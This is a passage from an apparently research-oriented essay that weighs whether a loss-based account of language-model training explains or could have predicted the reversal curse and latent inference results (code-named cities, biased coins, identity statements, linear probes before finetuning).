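An explanation that appeals to pretraining is more convincing if someone measures the relevant feature of the pretrained model before finetuning. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, did this for eleven models and 70 relations, such as that between a place and its continent.

In one experiment, researchers used an arbitrary animal to stand for each continent, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia. They finetuned models on statements about places, such as that Paris has the crab as its emblem, which the prompt described as coming from a novel. The models never saw the rule linking animals to continents. The researchers then tested whether the models would give the crab to Munich, which wasn't in the training data. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, and memorizing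 them would have been enough, so the training loss doesn't determine how a model treats Munich.

The researchers used the model as it was before finetuning to predict how well the animal labels would spread to new places. They trained a linear classifier, with its main settings fixed in advance, to read the continent from the network's activations at the place name. They used only places in the training set and measured how well the classifier did on places they had held back from it. The labels spread better for relations that the classifier could read better, with a correlation across relations of 0.87 to 0.92 in each of the eleven models. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for the number of answers, the number of training places, how common the places are in pretraining text, and how well the model could state the original fact.

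The last of those controls is the most informative. A model may answer correctly that Munich is in Europe but fail to use that fact when it learns the emblems. Mehri and Schütze call such facts inert, and facts that support further learning active. So a defender of the account can't just say that the model already knew the relevant fact. The model also has to represent it in a form that finetuning can use.

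A linear form might help because, in the bilinear model, a gradient step on one input affects another only as far as their vectors overlap. If the vectors for European places share a large component, every step that teaches "crab" for one place also raises the score for "crab" for the others. Without any overlap, the model has to learn the answer for each place separately.

The models' mistakes fit this explanation. When a model wrongly assigned Munich the zebra, the researchers mapped the zebra back to its continent, Asia, and checked whether the classifier or the pretrained model's own answers better predicted that error. The mistaken continent was more often among the classifier's top choices. A correlation across relations doesn't prove that linear form causes a label to spread, and the study tests only shared labels, not reversal or functions. But unlike most explanations that appeal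 to pretraining, this one rests on a measurement that could have failed to predict anything.

### Names that predict themselves

Ma and colleagues raised their model's score on reversed questions from almost nothing to about half by adding statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to one-directional facts. The strict account doesn't predict this improvement, and pretraining can't explain it, because the runs with and without these statements started from the same pretrained model.

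The nuclear norm from the theory of implicit bias suggests how identity statements could help. Suppose a table has a column for each name the model reads and a row for each name it can answer. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" puts a 1 in Alice's column and Bob's row. The identity statements put a 1 wherever the column and row have the same name. The remaining entry, x, in Bob's column and Alice's row, is the reversed fact.

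| | Reads "Alice" | Reads "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "Alice" | 1 | x |
| Answers "Bob" | 1 | 1 |

This is the table that made a model infer Raul's language, except that x is in a different position. Its nuclear norm is 2.24 when x is 0 and falls to its minimum of 2 when x is 1, so a bias towards a small nuclear norm fills in the reversed fact. Without the identity statements, the two diagonal entries are 0 and the norm is 1 + |x|, so the same bias leaves the reversed fact empty.

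This sketch leaves out the relation between the names, so it would fill in the reverse of "Alice is Bob's mother" just as readily as the reverse of a marriage. The model may also have learned the identity statements partly by copying the name from the prompt, which wouldn't fill in the diagonal and might explain why only half of the reversals worked. Still, the necessity claim is wrong here if we take it literally, because the reversed link didn't lower the loss on any trained token. The efficiency claim does better, since it could have predicted the direction of the effect if someone had specified the norm in advance.

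### Definitions from a reliable source

In a 2023 study, *Implicit Meta-Learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources*, Krasheninnikov and others marked definitions with tags. According to Treutlein and colleagues, the models learned whether a tag reliably agreed with their knowledge from pretraining, and this affected how they learned facts later in finetuning. The title suggests that a model learns a definition more fully when its tag has been reliable before.

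Suppose two new definitions use the same words and differ only in their tags, and the model predicts both equally badly. Learning either one would reduce the current loss by the same amount. If the model later uses one definition and ignores the other, the size of that reduction can't be the reason, which is awkward for an account based on the current loss.

The loss may still explain this indirectly, because a gradient step depends on the activations as well as the loss. If earlier training has made the activations for definitions with the reliable tag more similar to those for the later questions, their overlap in the bilinear model might be 0.6, compared with 0.1 for the other definitions. The same reduction in loss would then move the answers to later questions six times as far. Earlier training would have made later learning more useful as a side effect of reducing the loss at the time.

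That explanation requires that telling the tags apart helped reduce the loss in earlier training. For example, the model might have had to answer questions whose answers agreed with the definitions under one tag but not with those under the other. Researchers could remove all such questions and keep the tagged definitions. If the model still took in one kind of definition more fully, this case would count against the account unless some other prediction made the distinction useful.

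### Useful knowledge that does not form

The account also fails in the other direction, when a representation would lower the loss but training doesn't build it. The inert facts are one example. If a model knows that 20 places are in Europe, one link from Europe to the crab could replace 20 separate links, yet for some relations the model seems to store each example separately.

The memorized biographies are a more extreme example. In Allen-Zhu and Li's models, the link from a person's name to the employer mostly didn't form, even when each person appeared 1,350 times in training and the model had about 7,000 weights per person. Neither too few examples nor too few weights can explain that, though the calculation with five cues suggests that the efficiency claim can.

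A model can also learn a hidden variable and then fail to use it where it should be useful. In the cities task of *Connecting the Dots*, the finetuned models estimated distances well for faraway cities like those in training but did worse on cities less than 2,000 km from the hidden one. If "City 50337" gave the model access to everything it knows about Paris, the distance to Brussels would be easy. Treutlein and colleagues think the models had trouble giving distances unlike those in training. The loss can explain this, since each training step that makes long distances more probable makes short ones less probable. The wrong prediction comes from assuming that once finetuning has found the right concept, all the model's knowledge about it becomes available.

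Two-step recall raises a similar problem when both facts are new. Suppose a model learns in finetuning that a person lives in an invented city, and separately that people in that city speak an invented language. It is then asked which language people speak where the person lives. The necessity claim predicts that the model will fail, because no training document required this answer. But the model should have the lookup circuits that Feng and colleagues found, which did connect a new fact to an old one. A defender of the account who uses these circuits to explain how a model infers that John Doe's neighbors speak Japanese has to explain why they would not work here.

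The available evidence suggests that models struggle to combine things they have newly learned. Mehri and Schütze cite 2025 work by Zhao and others that found new facts hard to learn in combination. In the functions task, models barely beat the baseline when they applied one newly learned function to the result of another.

Where the network stores the facts may be part of the reason. In the experiments of Feng and colleagues, the network needed the first link in its early layers and the second in its late layers. Finetuning stored each fact in many layers, so both links could be in the right place. However, the second link would also have to respond to the city when the early layers merely recall it, as it did for Tokyo. The network has represented Tokyo since pretraining, but it may have no stable representation of an invented city to pass from one step to the next. If so, two new facts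 should combine more easily when a familiar city joins them. The results with functions give reason to doubt this, because the intermediate result was an ordinary number and the models still did badly.

### Sorting the cases

A model's success at a task refutes the strict claim if predicting the training tokens never required the ability and the model had not already learned the missing steps in pretraining. By this test, the identity statements refute it, and so do the models that learned to reverse facts about single symbols, which had no pretraining. The claim can account for several other cases if it adds a clause about pretraining that names the steps in advance. The remaining cases are undecided. The last column of the table lists results that would move each case to another group.

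| Case | Verdict on the strict claim | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Identity statements | Refutes it | No gain in a model trained from scratch, which would make pretraining part of the explanation |
| Reversal with single symbols | Refutes it | Failure once no other fact appears in both directions, which would mean that training had rewarded a rule for reversing |
| Inverting functions | Pretraining repairs it | Success at inverting an arbitrary table of pairs |
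| Choosing a name from a list | Pretraining repairs it | Right choices for people whom the model can't describe from their names |
| Symmetry with trained vectors | Pretraining and shared weights repair it | Symmetry for a new relation whose meaning the frozen network doesn't know |
| Stated facts that change behavior | Pretraining repairs it | The same change after pretraining that never showed the consequences of such statements |
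| Description-first facts with a list of names | Open | Success in a model whose pretraining text mostly put descriptions first |
| Definitions with a reliable tag | Open | A difference between tags when nothing in training rewarded it |
| Combining two new facts | Open | Reliable success when a familiar entity joins them |

The coin biases that models learned too strongly don't fit any of these groups. The models' predictions had a higher expected loss than guessing for the 0.8 coins, but a lower one for the 0.7 coins. The account can't explain either overshoot if OpenAI's finetuning service minimized the ordinary loss. Repeating the experiment on an open model, with a known loss and no earlier training on human feedback, would show whether gradient descent on that loss also overshoots.

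## Could both results have been derived from the account beforehand?

The loss-usefulness account relies on claims about pretraining to cover several awkward cases, and those claims were all made after the results they explain. An account can fit two findings well without having helped anyone predict them. People who reasoned along these lines left dated remarks in forum discussions, a talk and an interview, so we can compare what they expected with what they later found obvious.

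### Unsurprised, three days later

Berglund and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 21 September 2023. On 24 September Neel Nanda, who studies how networks compute their answers, explained on Twitter why he found the result unsurprising. (He is the commenter who compared a network's stored facts to a lookup table.)

Nanda worked out how a transformer might store the name of Tom Cruise's mother. An early layer adds information about the previous word to the position of "Cruise". A neuron in a later layer responds when the current word is "Cruise" and the previous one is "Tom", raising the probability of "Mary" as the next word and of "Lee" and "Pfeiffer" as the words after that. The neuron recognizes "Tom Cruise" through its input weights, but to produce "Tom Cruise" as an answer, the network would need the output weights of some other neuron. The gradient for one lookup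 therefore does not improve the other.

That argument contains both premises of the derivation (the missing term in the loss and the separate weights). It uses nothing from the new experiments, so someone could have written it a year earlier. But Nanda wrote it after he saw the result, and he doesn't claim to have forecast it. The blog post *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* (18 October 2023) is similar. The blogger was not very surprised either, and attributes the failure to the way networks look up knowledge, not to weak reasoning.

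Many others had expected the opposite. One reader of the forum post by Berglund and colleagues would have confidently predicted that the largest models could reverse facts, because they thought training compresses text into abstractions that a model can turn back into words in many ways. Another reader argued that "A is B" doesn't imply "B is A", since "the apple is red" doesn't mean that red is the apple, but admitted that they would probably have guessed that models could do it. One of the paper's authors had asked a number of AI researchers before publication, and many were surprised. But a third reader had wondered about the effect ever since a paper on editing facts in models mentioned it.

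### The same loss, the opposite forecast

Berglund and colleagues' reason to expect reversal also starts from predicting text. People often state facts in both orders, so a good meta-learner, one that notices how facts of a certain kind tend to appear and applies this to new ones, would make "B is A" more probable after training on "A is B". Their 2024 abstract no longer describes the failure as one of logical deduction, but it still includes this expectation.

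We can roughly estimate how much a habit of reversing facts would reduce the training loss. In the finetuning experiments, the right name had a log-probability of about −10.5 after its description. Raising its probability to 10% would cut the loss on that name from 10.5 nats to 2.3. If one fact in ten later appears in the other order, the habit reduces the loss by about 0.8 nats per fact, ignoring the small increase when some other word follows the description. Knowing the bias of the 0.7 coin reduces the loss by about 0.08 nats per flip. A forecaster who ranked representations by how much they would reduce the loss over a whole corpus would therefore have put reversal well ahead of the coin, but the models learned the coin's bias and did not learn to reverse facts.

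The forecast is correct only if "useful" means useful for the predictions in the current batch. Berglund and colleagues made this point when they called the gradient update myopic, but they were explaining a failure they had already found.

In the forum discussion, people still disagreed about what counted as useful. One reader argued that models don't learn reversals because reversals help predict so little text. For example, few documents ask who Tom Cruise's mother's son is, because nobody cares about her in her own right. The reader added that a two-way link is harder to build and would be false for many relations, since "A mothered B" doesn't mean that B mothered A. One of the paper's authors replied that a link from B to A should be useful even then, because sentences such as "B knows A" become more likely once the model has read that A mothered B.

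Later evidence goes against both. Coda-Forno and colleagues' next-token models failed at reversal although 99% of their facts appeared in both orders, so scarce text can't have been the obstacle for them. The single-symbol models in the binding experiments did learn to reverse, but after very long training. The finetuning experiments also found no sign of the weaker association that the author thought would be useful.

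### A biased coin, nine months early

In the same discussion, one of the paper's authors listed other inferences a model might or might not draw from its training data. One was that a coin is biased, which a reader could infer from many differently worded documents reporting its flips. Treutlein and colleagues published almost exactly this experiment in June 2024.

However, the author gave the coin as an example of reasoning that a model's basic pattern recognition doesn't automatically capture, not as a forecast. If the example suggests either outcome, it suggests that models would fail.

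Evans returned to the idea in a talk on 9 December 2023. Evans said that out-of-context reasoning includes statistical inference, such as fitting a distribution to samples. On a slide, Evans imagined a machine whose products measure 1 cm, 0.2 cm and 2 cm, with each length in a separate training document. The model should then be able to state the distribution and give the chance that a product is at least 4 cm long. (The slide's answer of 0.07 is only a placeholder. The distribution it names would give about 0.0001.)

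The same talk covered the reversal curse, so one audience heard about both findings six months before there was any evidence for the second. Evans ended with the open question of why out-of-context reasoning works in some cases and not in others. He came close to the loss-usefulness account once, when someone asked what determines which fact a model derives during training. He answered that the model might need some additional signal to direct it, but he didn't suggest in the talk that the signal is the loss on the trained tokens, as the account does. The account distinguishes his two examples, because knowing the distribution helps predict the next length, whereas knowing whose mother Mary Lee Pfeiffer is doesn't help predict any word in a sentence that begins with Tom Cruise.

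There is also a little evidence of what researchers expected just before the result. In the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, recorded a couple of months after the paper on latent inference, Evans said that most of its results had surprised him. He had informally asked various alignment researchers whether models could do this, and for most of the results they had said no. He gave no numbers and wished he had harder evidence. However, Treutlein and colleagues wrote that they picked their tasks partly on the intuition that the tasks could work, and that nearly every task they tried did, after some adjustment of the difficulty.

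Readers offered explanations soon after the result was published. The reader who proposed that each gradient step strengthens a connection to an existing concept called the results unsurprising, but added that this was how things looked "now". Another reader gave the clearest statement of the efficiency claim for latent inference, which is that the general solution is simpler and there is a gradient signal for it, at least if the network represents the concept linearly (as a direction in its activations). The same reader added, "I would not have predicted this." That comment appears under the June 2024 post but must date from 2025 or later, because it calls emergent misalignment the most famous example of the phenomenon.

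The views people held in 2023 didn't suggest this pair of results. The last column of the table extends each view to a case its holders weren't discussing.

| View of training | Reversing a fact | Stating a hidden variable |
|---|---|---|
| It compresses text into a model of the world | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| It produces a good meta-learner | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| It writes one-way lookups | Fails | Fails |
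| What happened | Fails | Often succeeds |

If training only stored lookups, a model would store the distances from City 50337 to Sydney and Tokyo without ever connecting them with Paris. Compression alone would lead the model to infer that the city is Paris, but also to name the ninth chancellor after seeing that fact only in the reverse order. The account improves on both views only if it gives a rule for when training compresses and when it stores a lookup.

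### Which steps follow from the loss

A derivation made in 2023 would have needed the following steps.

| Step | What it rests on | When someone could have known it |
|---|---|---|
| The loss on "A is B" contains no term for A given B | The loss | At any time |
| Training on that sentence leaves the reverse link alone | Mostly separate weights | Plausible before 2023, with measurements from 2023 |
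| Pretraining hasn't taught a general way to reverse stored facts | Experiment | September 2023 |
| Acting on the coin's bias improves predictions of its flips | The loss | At any time |
| Training finds the shared variable and not a memorized table | The efficiency claim | Not yet measured for these tasks |
| One small change serves both the training questions and new ones | Concepts shared from pretraining | 2025, for Gemma |
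| The model can put the variable into words | Links from pretraining | At any time, by testing the model before finetuning |

The first and fourth steps follow from the loss alone. Deriving the failure to reverse facts also requires one premise about the weights and another about what pretraining leaves out. Deriving latent inference requires more premises, and its missing steps are harder to supply.

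Wang and colleagues note that researchers had been steering models by adding a fixed vector to their activations since 2022, so a forecaster could have known that one vector can change a model's answers on many subjects. But nobody in these discussions had proposed that finetuning on distances would find such a vector by itself. The last step was the easiest to check before the experiment. A reader of the 2024 post pointed out that GPT-4 can discuss the function x−176 when a user writes it in the prompt, so the network must already have some way to represent it.

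The one-line account could have explained the opposite results about as convincingly. If models trained on the Scholz sentence had named him when asked about the ninth chancellor, a defender could have said that pretraining contains countless facts in both orders, so the network had learned to store a person and an office together. If models trained on distances had never named Paris, the defender could have said that no training token rewarded the name. The account rules out these outcomes only once its defender has specified which weights the two directions of a fact share and which concepts pretraining has already tied to words.

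One prediction about latent inference was recorded before it was tested. If finetuning attaches a function's name to a single concept, a model that has learned the right concept should both predict new values and define the function correctly. A reader of the 2024 post asked whether the two kinds of answer agree, and one of the researchers guessed that, across models and functions, accuracy on inputs outside the trained range would correlate with accuracy at defining the function. The correlation was only about 0.16. One model gave the right output for 1.75x on 82% of inputs outside the trained range, yet its definitions included "x * 2" and "x * 3.5". This was a quick check on existing models, and arithmetic mistakes could hide a real connection, but it gives little support to the idea that a model uses one learned concept to answer every kind of question.

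### What the account could have called

Two forecasts in the 2023 discussion of reversal follow from the loss, and both turned out largely right. One of the paper's authors expected bidirectional models such as BERT to escape the reversal curse, because they have to fill in "_ is B" as well as "A is _". A reader asked why training on reversed text wouldn't fix ordinary models, and several others agreed that it should, though one participant pointed out that nobody had checked. A later comment lists studies that tested it, including *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* and the reverse training of Golovneva and colleagues.

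Both forecasts got the details wrong because the forecasters reasoned about whole sentences. Word-by-word reversal and masking at a fixed rate both do badly when names are long. Someone could have predicted both failures from the account by writing down which token the model had to predict from which others.

These forecasts are also weak evidence for the account, because rival accounts lead to the same forecasts. Another reader objected that adding facts in the reverse order will obviously work. A better test would use a text in which the words come in the helpful order but the model can get the answer from somewhere else.

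A reader also raised that case in the discussion, proposing to add a sentence that begins with "She" after the one about Daphne Barrington and her film. The model would then read the film's title before a word that refers to the director. One of the paper's authors replied that the reversal curse doesn't apply to such texts, because they contain both orders. Under the account, the curse should still apply, because the model can predict "She" or a repeated name from the earlier mention. Allen-Zhu and Li's results with biographies that repeat the full name supported this the same year, and Coda-Forno and colleagues later tested it more cleanly by keeping the source visible throughout training.

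For latent inference, the account with its pretraining clause could have predicted that teaching a model a concept first makes it easier to learn under a new name. In the interview, Evans suggested testing this by training a model on a complicated function that it represents badly, then checking whether it had become better at learning that function. Imran and colleagues later found something similar when GPT-4o picked up a chatbot's habit faster after training on a description of the chatbot.

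Other results could not have been derived from the account beforehand. In his 2023 talk, Evans described finetuning models on facts about invented chatbots, such as one that replies in German. The models didn't act on the facts until the researchers added 300 paraphrases of each. The researchers also tried adding examples that showed the facts to be useful for prediction, which an account based on usefulness would have suggested first, but these turned out to be unnecessary. One of the researchers wrote in the forum discussion that they didn't understand why paraphrases help. The calculation with shared cues for memorized biographies suggests a reason, but it depends on the efficiency claim and came later. Nobody could have predicted from the loss alone that sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" would help a model reverse a fact about a marriage.

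### What a forecast would have to fix

Predicting either result from the account requires knowing which tokens the loss covers, and even careful readers got this wrong. Soon after the reversal paper, a blogger reported that GPT-3.5 could reverse a fact if the loss covered the whole sentence rather than only its ending. One of the paper's authors replied that their experiments had always covered the whole sentence. The blogger's result also held for Tom Cruise but not for an invented name, so the training may have made "Tom Cruise" a likelier answer to everything. Another reader noted that OpenAI doesn't guarantee what its finetuning service does, and could add a loss term for the reverse direction at any time without telling anyone.

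The account must also specify what would count as failure. One participant in the 2023 discussion did this for a rival theory, suggesting that weaker models should do better at reversal after finetuning because they have learned less firmly that an invented name belongs to nobody. This prediction was specific enough to test, and the paper's results already contradicted it, since the smallest model, with 350 million weights, did no better than the others.

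The untried control for the cities task is a good place to make a forecast now. One copy of an open model would train to predict the distances from a code-named city, and another copy would train on the same distances with each answer already in the question. A forecast would fix these points before any training:

1. The loss covers only the reply, and the questions, the number of examples, the order of the documents and the learning rate are the same for both copies.
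2. Before finetuning, the model can already name Paris from a description, and a linear classifier can read a city's location from the activations at its name.
3. The first copy names Paris in at least 40% of its answers. The second names it no more than five percentage points more often than it does for a different code.
4. If the second copy names Paris in 20% of its answers or more, the necessity claim is wrong about hidden variables. If the first copy predicts distances well but can't name the city, the pretraining clause is wrong about this model.

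The percentages are only examples, and a pilot run on another city could set better ones. If the model could plausibly memorize the distances instead, the forecast should also include a measurement of how far the weights move when a model memorizes arbitrary distances, because no prediction follows from the efficiency claim without it.

Both copies in this test read the same distances. If training compresses whatever text a model reads, both should be able to name Paris, and if it produces one-way lookups, neither should. The loss-usefulness account predicts that only the first copy will.
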